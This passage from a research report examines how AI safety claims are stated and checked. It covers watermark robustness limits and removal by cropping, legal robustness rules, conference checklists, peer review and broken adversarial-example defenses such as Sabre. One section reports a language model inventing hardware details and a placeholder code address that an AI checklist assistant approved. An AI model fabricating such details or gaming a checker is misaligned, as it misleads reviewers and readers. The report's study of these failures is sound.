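The theorem covers only attackers who want any good response to the prompt and don't mind losing the original one. This fits a student who needs an essay that would get the same grade, but not someone spreading a particular fake photograph, which has to stay recognizable. Zhang and colleagues accept that a watermark might resist an attacker who has to stay close to the original, and they leave that case open.

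### A limit on damage to the hidden code

*Watermarks in the Sand* doesn't quantify how much damage a watermark can withstand. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give an exact figure for one family of schemes in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. Three of them also worked on the earlier theorem.

They treat the watermark as a hidden string of symbols, each with q possible values. The detector has to ignore strings that have nothing to do with the key and to recognize damaged versions of the real one. No detector can do both reliably if the attacker may change more than a share

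1 − 1/q

of the symbols. For a string of bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half.

The limit exists because an attacker can replace every symbol with a random one. About 1/q of the replacements match the original by chance, so the share that changes is about 1 − 1/q. The result is random noise, which the detector must treat as unmarked. Tolerating more false positives helps little, because a detector that flags a share c of random strings will catch only about that share of the damaged watermarked strings. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that work right up to this limit, so no one can prove a stricter one for this model.

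This result does not assume that the attacker can judge quality, but it covers only schemes whose robustness depends on such a code, and it measures damage to the code, not to the picture. Francati and colleagues examined an image watermark that Gunn, Zhao and Song presented at ICLR in 2025. Cropping and resizing a picture changed about half of the hidden bits and erased the mark, but the picture still looked intact. Francati and colleagues describe the scheme as robust only to changes that affect each symbol independently. A crop shifts the whole picture, so this is probably another break outside the scheme's scope.

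SynthID-O still flagged 99.98% of marked pictures after geometric changes such as rotation. But the same edit can corrupt one scheme's code and barely affect another's, so a paper has to report which edits it tested and how strong they were.

### What a scheme can still promise

Researchers had to break image classifier defenses one by one to expose their hidden assumptions, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues exposes the assumptions behind all watermarks at once. Anyone who claims strong robustness now has to say which of the theorem's premises fails. For example, the attacker might be unable to judge quality well enough, might find it too expensive to make enough changes, or might have to preserve one particular picture. SynthID-Image in effect relies on attacks being too expensive. Designers can also claim weaker robustness. Zhang and colleagues consider weak watermarks useful for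 filtering training data and for making misinformation more expensive to produce.

A promise about false positives is much easier to keep than one about removal, because it concerns people who aren't attacking anything. Gowal and colleagues describe a method that compares a new image x with n images known to be unmarked:

p(x) = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

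With 999 unmarked images, p(x) can be as low as 0.001 only if x scores higher than all of them. Flagging only such images keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, however the scores are distributed. This guarantee requires new images to resemble the 999. Otherwise the rate can be much higher, as with the summaries in the earlier table, where a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary text produced a rate of 27.5%.

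Fernandez considers a provably low false positive rate essential, because platforms would check millions of items and no experiment could confirm a rate that low. In one comparison on altered images, a watermark caught as many generated pictures as a detector that looks for traces left by the generator, with a false positive rate ten million times lower. But a proven low rate does not protect against forgery, because a forger designs the picture to set off the watermark detector.

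A guarantee against watermark removal has to assume limits on what the attacker can do. In *RAW*, Xian, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024) prove one for images altered by no more than a fixed amount. They promise a bound on "the false positive rate for misclassifying a watermarked image", but their statistical test starts by assuming that the image is watermarked, so the guarantee seems to concern missed watermarks, which most other papers call false negatives.

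An attacker who redraws the picture with another model can change it by more than the fixed amount. For such attacks, Xian and colleagues report only measurements. A marked image scored higher than an unmarked one with probability 0.82, compared with 0.48 for earlier methods and 0.5 for guessing. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how many marked images the detector would catch at a low false positive rate.

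Fernandez, who co-invented Stable Signature, states the limits of watermarking most directly, writing in a thesis that watermarks "keep honest people honest". The aim is to deter 99% of the population by making removal difficult enough that nobody does it by accident, not to stop criminal organizations and hostile states, which can train their own generators without watermarks.

This makes the excluded attackers clear, although the 99% is a goal, not a measurement. The thesis also says that removing a watermark always damages quality, which is hard to reconcile with the small losses Zhang and colleagues measured or with the crop that left a picture looking intact. The scope appears only in the final chapter, while the summary at the front calls watermarks "robustly detectable" and mentions limitations without naming any.

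### Robustness in law

Laws now require robust watermarks without specifying what they must survive. Nemecek and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) quote two examples. The European Union's AI Act requires marking techniques that are "effective and robust as far as this is technically feasible". California's AI Transparency Act requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as is feasible. *SoK* had also found such texts vague.

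Nemecek and colleagues object that no standard or code has yet supplied the numbers for watermarks. They don't blame the laws themselves for omitting them; the US Clean Air Act also leaves its pollution limits to an agency. According to their 2026 text, the EU's code of practice names no marking technique because no single one has all the properties the EU AI Act requires, and companies use their own tests until common benchmarks exist. California has moved its start date to match the EU's. The US federal order that called for work on watermarking was withdrawn in 2025.

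Companies have begun to comply in their own ways. OpenAI introduced a text watermark in 2026 that applies only in the EU or when customers opt in, and outsiders have to apply for access to the detector.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that, for sensitive uses such as elections and education, a detector should still flag at least 90% of marked outputs after a specified set of changes, with a false positive rate of at most 1%. In their own tests, the image and video schemes met this standard. SynthID-Text fell short even on unaltered text, where the detector flagged 86.6% of marked outputs.

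That would give "robust" a definition that auditors can check, but the basic certificate would cover only routine edits. The team argues that this fits the laws because the laws address what happens to content as it circulates, not attackers. This argument is stronger for the EU's wording than for California's, since California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" suggests deliberate attempts at removal. The team proposes a separate certificate for resistance to deliberate attacks, so a regulator who required only the basic one could approve a watermark that is easy to remove on purpose.

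## Conference checklists and whether they changed reporting

Conference organizers can refuse to review papers that break their rules. Since 2019, several large AI conferences have used that power to require authors to complete a checklist of questions about what their paper contains. The current checklists of NeurIPS and the main language processing conferences include a question about limitations but none about a threat model.

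### What NeurIPS asks

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a required broader impact statement in 2020. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's program chairs, built on both with a single checklist. They wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the weaknesses and possible harms of their work. One question was "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" The chairs accepted "no" in some cases and promised to tell reviewers to reward candor about limitations.

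In its 2022 guidance, NeurIPS asked authors to point out strong assumptions, consider what would happen if these failed, and reflect on the scope of their claims. This comes close to asking for a threat model. The guidance's examples include assuming noise-free data, a face recognition program that struggles in low light, and a speech recognition program that can't handle technical jargon, but none of these involves someone trying to make the system fail. A researcher with a new jailbreak defense could therefore follow the guidance conscientiously without mentioning what the attacker knows.

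Authors must also say whether their abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope", and under the guidance, important assumptions and limitations belong there. If the Harry Potter and WMDP papers had followed this rule, their warnings about adversarial prompts and false confidence would have appeared on the first pages. For every theoretical result, authors must state the full set of assumptions, which holds proofs to a stricter standard than experiments. This requirement would cover SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, for example, but not the two jailbreak defenses whose assumptions Pratap and colleagues had to infer.

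The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has sixteen questions. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, reprints all of them with answers. The question headed "Safeguards" concerns precautions for releasing risky models or data, not how well a defense works. In its 2026 template, NeurIPS warns that it will reject without review any paper that lacks a checklist, and that it will publish the final answers with the paper. In 2021, authors could omit their answers from accepted papers.

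### The language conferences and other venues

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional branches run the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), where many papers on language model safeguards appear. In 2020, they introduced an NLP Reproducibility Checklist. Its 19 items covered topics like code, data, computing equipment and training settings, but none covered limitations.

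A second list, the Responsible NLP Research checklist, followed for the 2022 NAACL conference. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, it drew heavily on the 2021 NeurIPS list. Its question about limitations is word for word the same, so it has the same gap about attackers.

| Checklist | Limitations | Assumptions | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Reproducibility Checklist, 2020–2021 | No question | No question | No question |
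| NeurIPS, 2022 | "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" | "Did you state the full set of assumptions of all theoretical results?" | No question |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" | Full set required for each theoretical result | No question |
| Responsible NLP, as used in 2025 | "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" | No question | No question |

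The ACL conferences go further than NeurIPS by requiring a section titled "Limitations" that doesn't count toward the page limit, so cutting it frees no space for results. ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing system, also requires authors to give a section reference for most "yes" answers on its Responsible NLP checklist and a reason or the missing information for each "no". It rejects papers that systematically fail to provide these. Starting with EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, ACL conferences publish the answers with accepted papers, as announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*.

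Other venues have asked for narrower statements. In 2025, ICML required a statement on broader impact, ICLR encouraged one on reproducibility, and USENIX Security, a leading security conference, required sections on research ethics and open science. Authors can complete these statements without describing an attacker.

### How a checklist could change a paper

The simplest way a checklist can help is by reminding authors to describe an attacker they had in mind but forgot to mention. NeurIPS put its questions in the paper template so that authors would see them early, but many probably still answer just before the deadline. At that point they can add a description of the attacker in ten minutes, but they can't run a week of adaptive attacks. A reminder is therefore more likely to get authors to state their assumptions than to test them. It also works only for the things it mentions, and a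 general question about limitations may produce only a remark about computing costs.

Publishing checklist answers gives authors another reason to be truthful, since a false "yes" could embarrass them. This works only if the answers are specific enough to be false and readers check them. Koriche and Bounia support their "yes" on limitations with one sentence saying that the last section covers assumptions, scope and effects on performance. Theirs isn't a defense paper, but the same sentence would fit almost any paper, including a defense with no stated attacker. On the question about licenses for existing data and software, they answered "N/A", which the guidelines reserve for papers that use no such material, yet their explanation names a public source of datasets and two software libraries. This harmless mistake was published even though the answers were mandatory and public.

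Reviewers could check the authors' answers. NeurIPS tells authors in the template that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but its handbook for the same year only invites reviewers to "feel free to use" it. Authors may also put the supporting material for any answer in an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read. Authors could therefore list the attackers their defense excludes only in an appendix, correctly answer "yes", and have the paper go through review without anyone reading that list.

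The reviewing criteria help a little. In 2026, NeurIPS asks reviewers whether authors are "careful and honest" about strengths and weaknesses. For papers inspired by a practical use, reviewers also consider whether that use is real. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar request, that defense papers name an actual system. But authors choose their own category and can submit a defense as a general paper.

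Organizers could also reject papers for poor checklist answers. NeurIPS deliberately avoids this in most cases, because authors would learn to write "yes" if "no" led to rejection. A defense paper can therefore omit its threat model without breaking a rule. NeurIPS does warn that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to the question about whether the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope. This exception may do some harm, since it gives authors who have overstated their scope the strongest reason to say that they haven't. ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper for misleading answers, but only if someone checks them against the paper.

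### Answers from 10,405 submissions

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed answers to the older ACL checklist from four conferences held in 2020 and 2021. They excluded 3,250 of the 13,655 submissions because the authors had withdrawn them or the organizers had rejected them without review. The remaining 10,405 include papers that reviewers later rejected, which makes the sample unusually complete. Authors answered "yes" to 62.7% of the items.

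To find out whether reporting had improved, the team compared papers accepted under the checklist with 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, which predated it. Earlier researchers, including Smith and Dodge, had recorded which of ten items each of those 50 papers reported. The papers accepted under the checklist had higher reporting rates on eight of the ten items.

This is the best available evidence that a checklist improved reporting in AI papers, but it is weak. The 2018 figures come from readers, whereas the later ones come from authors describing their own work, which could make the improvement look larger. With only 50 papers, a rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The 2018 sample contained only papers with experiments, while the later one included some to which the items didn't apply, which would make the improvement look smaller. Magnusson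 and colleagues mention both biases and describe the increase only as possible.

The answers hardly changed after the checklist's introduction. Excluding items whose wording or format had changed, the average difference between any two of the four conferences was at most 2.2 percentage points. This is consistent with the checklist having caused one quick improvement and nothing further, or having had no effect at all.

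Authors answered "yes" to every question in 664 submissions (6.4%), although few papers would have reported all of the items, so some authors clearly did not take the questions seriously. These papers' acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Otherwise, papers with more "yes" answers tended to be accepted more often. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that reviewers were judging the papers and not the ticked boxes. If so, these authors gained little from false "yes" answers, but the pattern also suggests that reviewers weren't using the checklist much.

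At two of the conferences, 17.0% of reviewers said the checklist answers were very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. At NeurIPS in 2019, 34% of reviewers found a similar checklist useful, though they could also answer that they had not read it.

Admitting a serious omission did not always lead to rejection, which supports the assurance that a "no" answer does not rule out acceptance. In about 650 submissions, authors reported collecting new data but admitted that they did not describe how. Reviewers accepted 28.9% of the submissions that neither described their data collection nor shared the data, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. This also means that some authors admitted an omission without fixing it, and some reviewers did not insist that they fix it.

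### Whether authors are ticking boxes

The newer ACL checklist does include limitations. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (August 2026), Jinnath and Zhao collected the checklist answers for all 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers in the main program (1,809) and Findings, a second tier of accepted papers (1,405). With 23 questions per paper, that gave 73,922 answers. They used a language model to extract the answers from the published files, then checked its output for 71 papers against the originals and found three errors in 2,911 items.

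Limitations were among the topics with the most "yes" answers, as expected at a conference that requires a section with that title. Far fewer authors answered "yes" about risks. According to Jinnath and Zhao, 53% of authors in the main program dismissed the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" They count 223 "no" answers, about 12% of the papers. If the 53% covers everyone who did not answer "yes", most of the others must have chosen "N/A", which requires no explanation and is therefore an easier way to skip the question than "no".

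The study also looked at 2,074 "no" answers that authors were supposed to explain. In 213 cases they wrote nothing, and in 721 they wrote at most ten words. Jinnath and Zhao classify both groups, 44.9% of the total, as inadequate. The blank answers are clear failures, but the short ones are harder to judge because the study measured length and not content. One of its own examples of a proper explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would be classified as inadequate. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge this weakness and recommend that people read the answers.

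Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. The form has general questions, such as whether the authors used human annotators, followed by detailed ones that apply only if the answer is "yes". In 281 main-program papers (15.5%), the authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one of its details. The rate in Findings was 18.1%. The abstract gives a figure of 6% of all checklists, which is much lower than both rates. None of the contradictions was in the part about limitations and risks, which applies to every paper and has no general question.

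The most revealing check on the limitations question would be to read the sections that authors cite and see whether they answer it. The dataset links about 91% of the references to the text of the paper, so this is possible, but Jinnath and Zhao had not done it. They did notice that some authors who claimed to discuss risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters.

The answer to the question in their title is a partial yes. Many authors filled in the form carelessly, and many avoided the question about risks. The study can't show whether authors would have disclosed less without the checklist, because it covers one conference in one year and has no pre-checklist papers for comparison. It also leaves out rejected papers, which Magnusson and colleagues were able to include.

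### An AI assistant for checklists

Software might do the checking if authors are careless and reviewers are busy. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which authors could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant read the paper and each of the 15 answers on that year's checklist, then gave written feedback and marked each answer as fine or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

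In *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues report that the tool received 234 submissions, covering 184 of that year's 17,491 NeurIPS papers, or about 1%. Some authors used the tool more than once. All the participants were volunteers, and there was no comparison group. Among the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after, about 70% found the feedback useful and about 70% planned to make changes.

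Of the 35 responses that described specific planned changes, 14 mentioned improving the explanations on the checklist, six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing, and at most two mentioned the discussion of limitations. For most of these authors, the assistant seems to have improved the checklist more than the paper's account of its limitations.

Its judgments were also hard to use. It flagged at least eight of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, and 12 or more in over half of them. If almost every paper gets a long list of warnings, a warning about a missing assumption is easy to overlook. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

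The researchers then tested what would happen if a conference used such a tool to enforce its checklist. They gave a second language model the authors' explanations and the assistant's feedback, and let it rewrite the explanations, but not the papers, in three rounds. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Goldberg and colleagues scored the final explanations again three times each, so the improvement did not come just from keeping the luckiest score. In some cases the second model invented a description of computer hardware, or supplied a placeholder web address for code that did not exist, and the assistant approved both.

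In this report's terms, that was an adaptive attack on a checking tool. NeurIPS (2024) concluded from the experiment that the tool could help authors but might be "a poor substitute for human review". The exact error rates are out of date because language models have improved greatly since GPT-4. Better models would also help authors write more convincing explanations, so a checking tool would need new tests against those explanations.

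### Why a rise after a checklist is not an effect

If a conference adds a checklist question about threat models and a later study finds more papers with threat models, two separate errors could make the question look more effective than it was.

One comes from relying on authors' own answers. Let D₀ be the share of papers that stated a threat model before the change, as counted by readers, and D₁ the share afterwards, counted in the same way. Let Y₁ be the share of authors who *say* that they stated one after the change. A study that compares Y₁ with D₀, as Magnusson and colleagues had to do for other items, measures

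Y₁ − D₀ = (Y₁ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₀).

The difference between authors' checklist answers and what earlier papers reported includes both overclaiming and any real change in the papers. Overclaiming can be large. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of authors said their code was available at submission, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. If overclaiming about threat models were equally common, a conference where nothing had changed would appear to have improved by 11 percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues applied the same correction to the 45.9% of NLP submissions that claimed to link to code, and estimated that about 33% actually did.

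The other error is to credit the checklist with all of D₁ − D₀ when other things changed at the same time. In research on image classifiers, for example, the rise in adaptive testing that Tramèr and colleagues reported was nearly complete by 2020, a year before the NeurIPS Paper Checklist began. Critical re-evaluations and published guides are a more likely cause, but someone who compared defenses from 2017 and 2022 would find a large improvement and might credit the checklist.

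Even comparing NeurIPS papers from 2020 and 2021 would not isolate the checklist's effect. The conference raised its page limit from eight to nine in the same year that it introduced the checklist, so authors also had more room to discuss limitations. The ACL conferences have both a checklist question about limitations and a rule requiring a section on them. If their papers discuss limitations more than they used to, the rule is the more obvious explanation.

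A comparison with another conference can remove changes that affect the whole field. If A₀ and A₁ are the rates before and after at a conference that adopts a question, and B₀ and B₁ the rates at one that does not, the estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

In an invented example, the reporting rate rises from 40% to 60% at the first conference and from 45% to 58% at the second. Subtracting the second conference's 13-point rise from the first's 20-point rise gives an estimated effect of seven percentage points. This assumes that the two rates would have risen equally without the first conference's checklist. The estimate would also be too low if the effect spread to the second conference, since authors often submit a rejected paper elsewhere and may keep a threat model they added because of the checklist.

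Random assignment avoids most of these problems, and biomedical researchers have tried it. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) ran a trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* that randomly assigned whether authors had to submit a completed ARRIVE checklist. The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts, of which the journal accepted 762. Trained assessors read the accepted papers, so the results did not depend on authors' own answers.

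No paper in either group met all the guidelines. The only clear improvement was in the share of papers that adequately described how the animals were kept, which rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

The trial gives a reason to doubt that a long form at submission will change a paper much. Like authors submitting to *PLOS ONE*, authors at AI conferences have by then finished their experiments and written most of the text. But full compliance with dozens of requirements is a harsh standard, and the one success is encouraging for threat models. Authors can describe an animal's housing from their records after an experiment, but they can't go back and randomize the animals. Similarly, a defense's authors can still describe the attacker they had in mind, but they can't add missing attacks by filling in a form. A question about threat models might therefore get more authors to state their assumptions, but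 not to test them.

The comparison is limited because animal research has different habits and reviewers, and *PLOS ONE* did not publish the checklists, whereas NeurIPS and the ACL conferences now do. A trial at an AI conference would be more convincing. It would also be practical, since NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its reviewing process. NeurIPS could show an extra question about the attacker to a randomly chosen half of authors, then have readers who don't know which group each paper belongs to check for a threat model. If 400 of the papers proposed defenses and the question raised the share with a threat model from 60% to 75%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 6 to 24 percentage points, enough to show that the question had some effect.

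### What a "yes" means for a defense paper

None of these studies separates defense papers from others. Magnusson and colleagues had answers without titles, so they could not have identified the defense papers. Jinnath and Zhao had the titles but did not sort papers by subject beyond the two programs, and Goldberg and colleagues did not report what their volunteers' papers were about. We therefore don't know whether researchers who publish defenses answer these questions more or less carefully than other authors.

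Authors can truthfully answer "yes" to the limitations question and still leave out almost any of the information that earlier sections found missing. The mild remark about adversarial attacks in the concept erasure paper by Chatthee and colleagues would justify a "yes", and so would the warning in the appendix of the WMDP paper. An acknowledgment that only English prompts were tested could also justify one, even if the paper didn't specify whether the attacker knew about the defense.

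The checklist's wording is part of the problem, because authors can truthfully answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question after disclosing very little. A question such as "What does the attacker know about the defense?" would be harder to answer with stock wording. Authors would have to specify an attacker, and later evaluators could judge the paper against that description. A second question could ask which of the stated attackers the experiments included, so that authors would have to separate what they assumed from what they tested. Authors could still give vague or false answers, but reviewers could spot those more easily than a false "yes".

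Researchers could already use Jinnath and Zhao's dataset to check how often defense papers that answer "yes" on limitations state a threat model. The dataset has the title of each EMNLP 2025 paper, its checklist answers and most of the sections those answers refer to. Researchers could select the defense papers, read the sections cited for limitations, and record whether each one states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. If 3% of the papers proposed defenses, there would be about 96, enough to estimate the share that state a threat model to within ten percentage points.

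## Peer review and correction after publication

Reviewers decide whether to accept a paper, whatever its authors answer on a checklist, so authors have a strong reason to state a defense's weaknesses or leave them out, depending on how they expect reviewers to react.

### What authors risk by admitting a weakness

Suppose a team suspects that an attacker who knows how its defense works could get past it. The team can admit this in the paper or leave it out. Let h be the chance of acceptance if the team admits the weakness, u the chance if it keeps quiet and no reviewer notices, f the chance if it keeps quiet and a reviewer does notice, and q the probability that a reviewer notices. Admitting the weakness improves the paper's chances only if

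h > (1 − q)u + qf.

With invented values of 30% for h, 40% for u and 10% for f, honesty pays only if q is above one third.

*REAL ML* (2022), a guide to writing about limitations, acknowledges that authors may fear rejection, but says reviewers may be more likely to reject a paper if they discover a limitation the authors did not mention. In the notation above, this means f is lower than h. That is plausible, but it persuades a self-interested author only if q is also high. Reviewers can easily see that a paper has no adaptive attack, but they are much less likely to notice a faulty one, because finding the fault usually requires running the code.

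Authors face a similar problem in deciding how much to claim. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorts the weaknesses named in reviews into 14 themes, including insufficient evidence for broad claims and a method's restricted applicability. Reviewers may raise the first complaint if an author claims to stop all jailbreaks, and the second if the claim covers only a fixed list of prompts. The broad claim is easier to promote, but testing it properly would take far more attacks.

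Reviewers often cite strong performance on established benchmarks as a key reason for acceptance and consistently penalize weak experiments, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026). In *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?*, Fytas, Rizos and Specia (2021) studied ICLR submissions and found that originality, clarity and substance were the main qualities behind recommendations to accept. Neither result shows how reviewers respond when authors admit a weakness.

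*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers ask whether they might also have accepted a less careful version of the same paper. For a defense, the answer may often be yes, because a stronger attack lowers the reported accuracy, and a reviewer who compares only the numbers will prefer the team that tested less. Reviewers do sometimes accept modest numbers, though. One of the two defenses that survived the 2018 re-evaluation had claimed only 16% accuracy.

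The NeurIPS review form, reprinted in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), says that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. No one appears to have measured whether reviewers follow this advice. The nearest evidence comes from *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), which found a correlation of about 0.01 between a topic's use of promotional words in paper titles and its acceptance rate. This is weak evidence against the idea that hype helps papers get accepted, because the test compared averages for whole topics, and bold papers could still do better than cautious ones within a topic.

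Researchers could probably study directly whether reviewers hold an admitted weakness against a paper more or less than one they found themselves. *BAGELS* (2025) collects limitations from papers and from their public reviews, and researchers could match the two. They would also need rejected papers, which many collections of reviews lack. For example, *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) covers only papers that one journal accepted.

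### Whether defenses face a stricter standard

Some researchers think the field already asks too much of defenses. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues (189 to 90) and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues (332 to 297). The AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI each had more defense papers than attack papers.

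The overall ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and only five defenses, and leaving it out would lower the ratio to 1.10 to 1. A review of defenses with mathematical proofs cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, and leaving out only that review would raise the ratio to 1.92 to 1.

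Citation counts also don't show acceptance rates. The ratio R of cited attack papers to cited defense papers is a product of three other ratios:

R = (s_att / s_def) × (p_att / p_def) × (c_att / c_def),

where s is the number of papers submitted, p the share that reviewers accept, and c the share of accepted papers that later reviews cite. Only the middle ratio concerns peer review. If researchers sent security conferences twice as many attack papers as defense papers, R would be about 2 even if reviewers accepted both kinds equally often. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how the reviews represent the field, and gives no acceptance rates.

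Part of Zhang's argument is that an attack paper only has to show that one attack works, possibly on one version of one model, while a defense paper makes a claim about every attacker in its scope. Reviewers can't remove that logical difference. But Zhang also describes defensive claims as "implicitly universal", which authors can change by stating a threat model.

Accepted papers do not suggest that reviewers enforce a strict standard. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr's team broke in 2020 all came from leading AI conferences. These examples are all accepted papers, so they can't show how many sound defenses reviewers rejected. Reviewers could be too lenient with defenses that report high numbers and too harsh with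 those that report modest ones. This would explain both Zhang's complaint and the broken papers, but there is good evidence only for the leniency.

### After a published defense fails

Journals can print corrections and retract articles. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest machine learning conferences generally do neither. They have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no procedure for attaching a correction. They also can't force authors to withdraw a paper, and authors rarely withdraw one voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

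Critics can post public comments on ICLR submissions, but few people see them. *Distill*, an online journal, published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, but the critique has 2% as many citations as the paper. Critics can also use blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks the criticism and the original authors can dismiss it until people lose interest. Some critics never write up what they found. Schaeffer and colleagues say they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because there is little published research on what happens to such critiques.

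Leaderboards such as RobustBench correct some results without a formal critique by listing a lower accuracy than the paper reported. But someone who reads only the paper won't see the new number.

In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper claiming that condensing training data could produce accurate and private models. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline. They also showed that one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than the result, which made the theorem meaningless. They could identify this flaw because the paper stated the assumption.

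InstaHide is a method for protecting training data. Carlini objected in 2020 that the InstaHide paper called the algorithm private "without ever saying what that means", so no one could write a paper that claimed to break it. In this report's terms, a successful attack on InstaHide would be a break without stated scope.

Critiques of defenses can also contain errors. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported breaking stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of a network. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that they had reimplemented the defense incorrectly, which made it weaker. Their original attack did not work on the correct version, but a new attack cut that version's accuracy to 0.1%. The team that challenged the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense also found errors in its own experiments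 and revised its claims. Both defenses still proved weaker than reported, but the first critiques were wrong about how, or how badly, the defenses failed.

### The Sabre dispute

Sabre is a defense that filters and reconstructs an image before classification. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it in *Sabre* at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, argues that the paper's own figures should have led reviewers to reject it.

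One figure shows more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. That limit allows the gray-square attack described earlier, which would hold any classifier to about 10% accuracy because there are ten digits to choose from. Another figure shows higher accuracy under attack (94%) than on unaltered pictures (83%). Reviewers could have noticed both problems without running any code.

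Carlini then examined the code and found a bug in the evaluation. Correcting one line of code reduced the defense's accuracy under attack to 0%. The attack was otherwise the paper's own, so the defense failed within its stated threat model. Diallo and Patras had stated how far the attacker could alter a picture and had tested the defense within those limits, but the bug kept the test from working properly.

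Diallo and Patras disputed several of these points. They said accuracy was higher under attack because the defense removes noise from pictures. Carlini replied that an attacker would then do better to leave the picture alone, which means the attacks in the paper were very weak.

They also said that their first code release was incomplete, and supplied a new version with a component that the paper had not described. They argued that the component was not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space for details. Carlini accepts that research code can contain bugs, especially after authors tidy it for release, but argues that the paper should describe any component the defense needs to work. That seems right, because someone who followed the paper alone to build Sabre would apparently have built a defense that didn't work. But the omission doesn't show bad faith, because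 the authors may not have realized how much the defense depended on that component.

Carlini defeated the new version by changing one more line. The authors replied that the defense needed another adjustment for color photographs, but for six weeks they did not supply or describe it. Carlini emailed them six times and then asked the conference's program chairs for help, without success. On May 6, 2024, about two weeks before the conference, Carlini published the criticism in a blog post and a paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. The authors sent new code in late May, with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke that version by disabling a single line. None of these repairs could have made the original claim correct, because each one produced a different defense from the one reviewers had accepted.

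The paper's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists no correction, though the publisher could have posted one elsewhere. The same conference had accepted a defense paper with an even more obvious error the previous year. That paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time even when each pixel could change by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Carlini blames reviewers who lacked either the expertise or the time to review properly. This account, including its summary of the authors' replies, comes from one side of the dispute. But the argument about the gray square is simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

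### Code release, artifact review and earlier testing

Public code made it possible to find the bug in Sabre, but it becomes less useful as it ages. While building AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark of published defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues chose 211 papers on adversarial example defenses with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of them (22%), and most of the rest still failed after a few hours of work. The usual causes were outdated software libraries and missing instructions. These failures make it hard for outsiders to check the papers' claims, though the team stresses that a failure doesn't mean the paper is wrong.

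In artifact review, a committee examines the code and data behind a paper, often by trying to reproduce its main results. For a defense, this could reveal missing components or results that the code can't reproduce. It might not have caught the first bug in Sabre, which was in the evaluation code, because a committee that ran the same code would probably have got the same inflated accuracy. To catch such an error, the committee would have to run its own attack or check the results against known limits, such as the 10% ceiling for gray squares.

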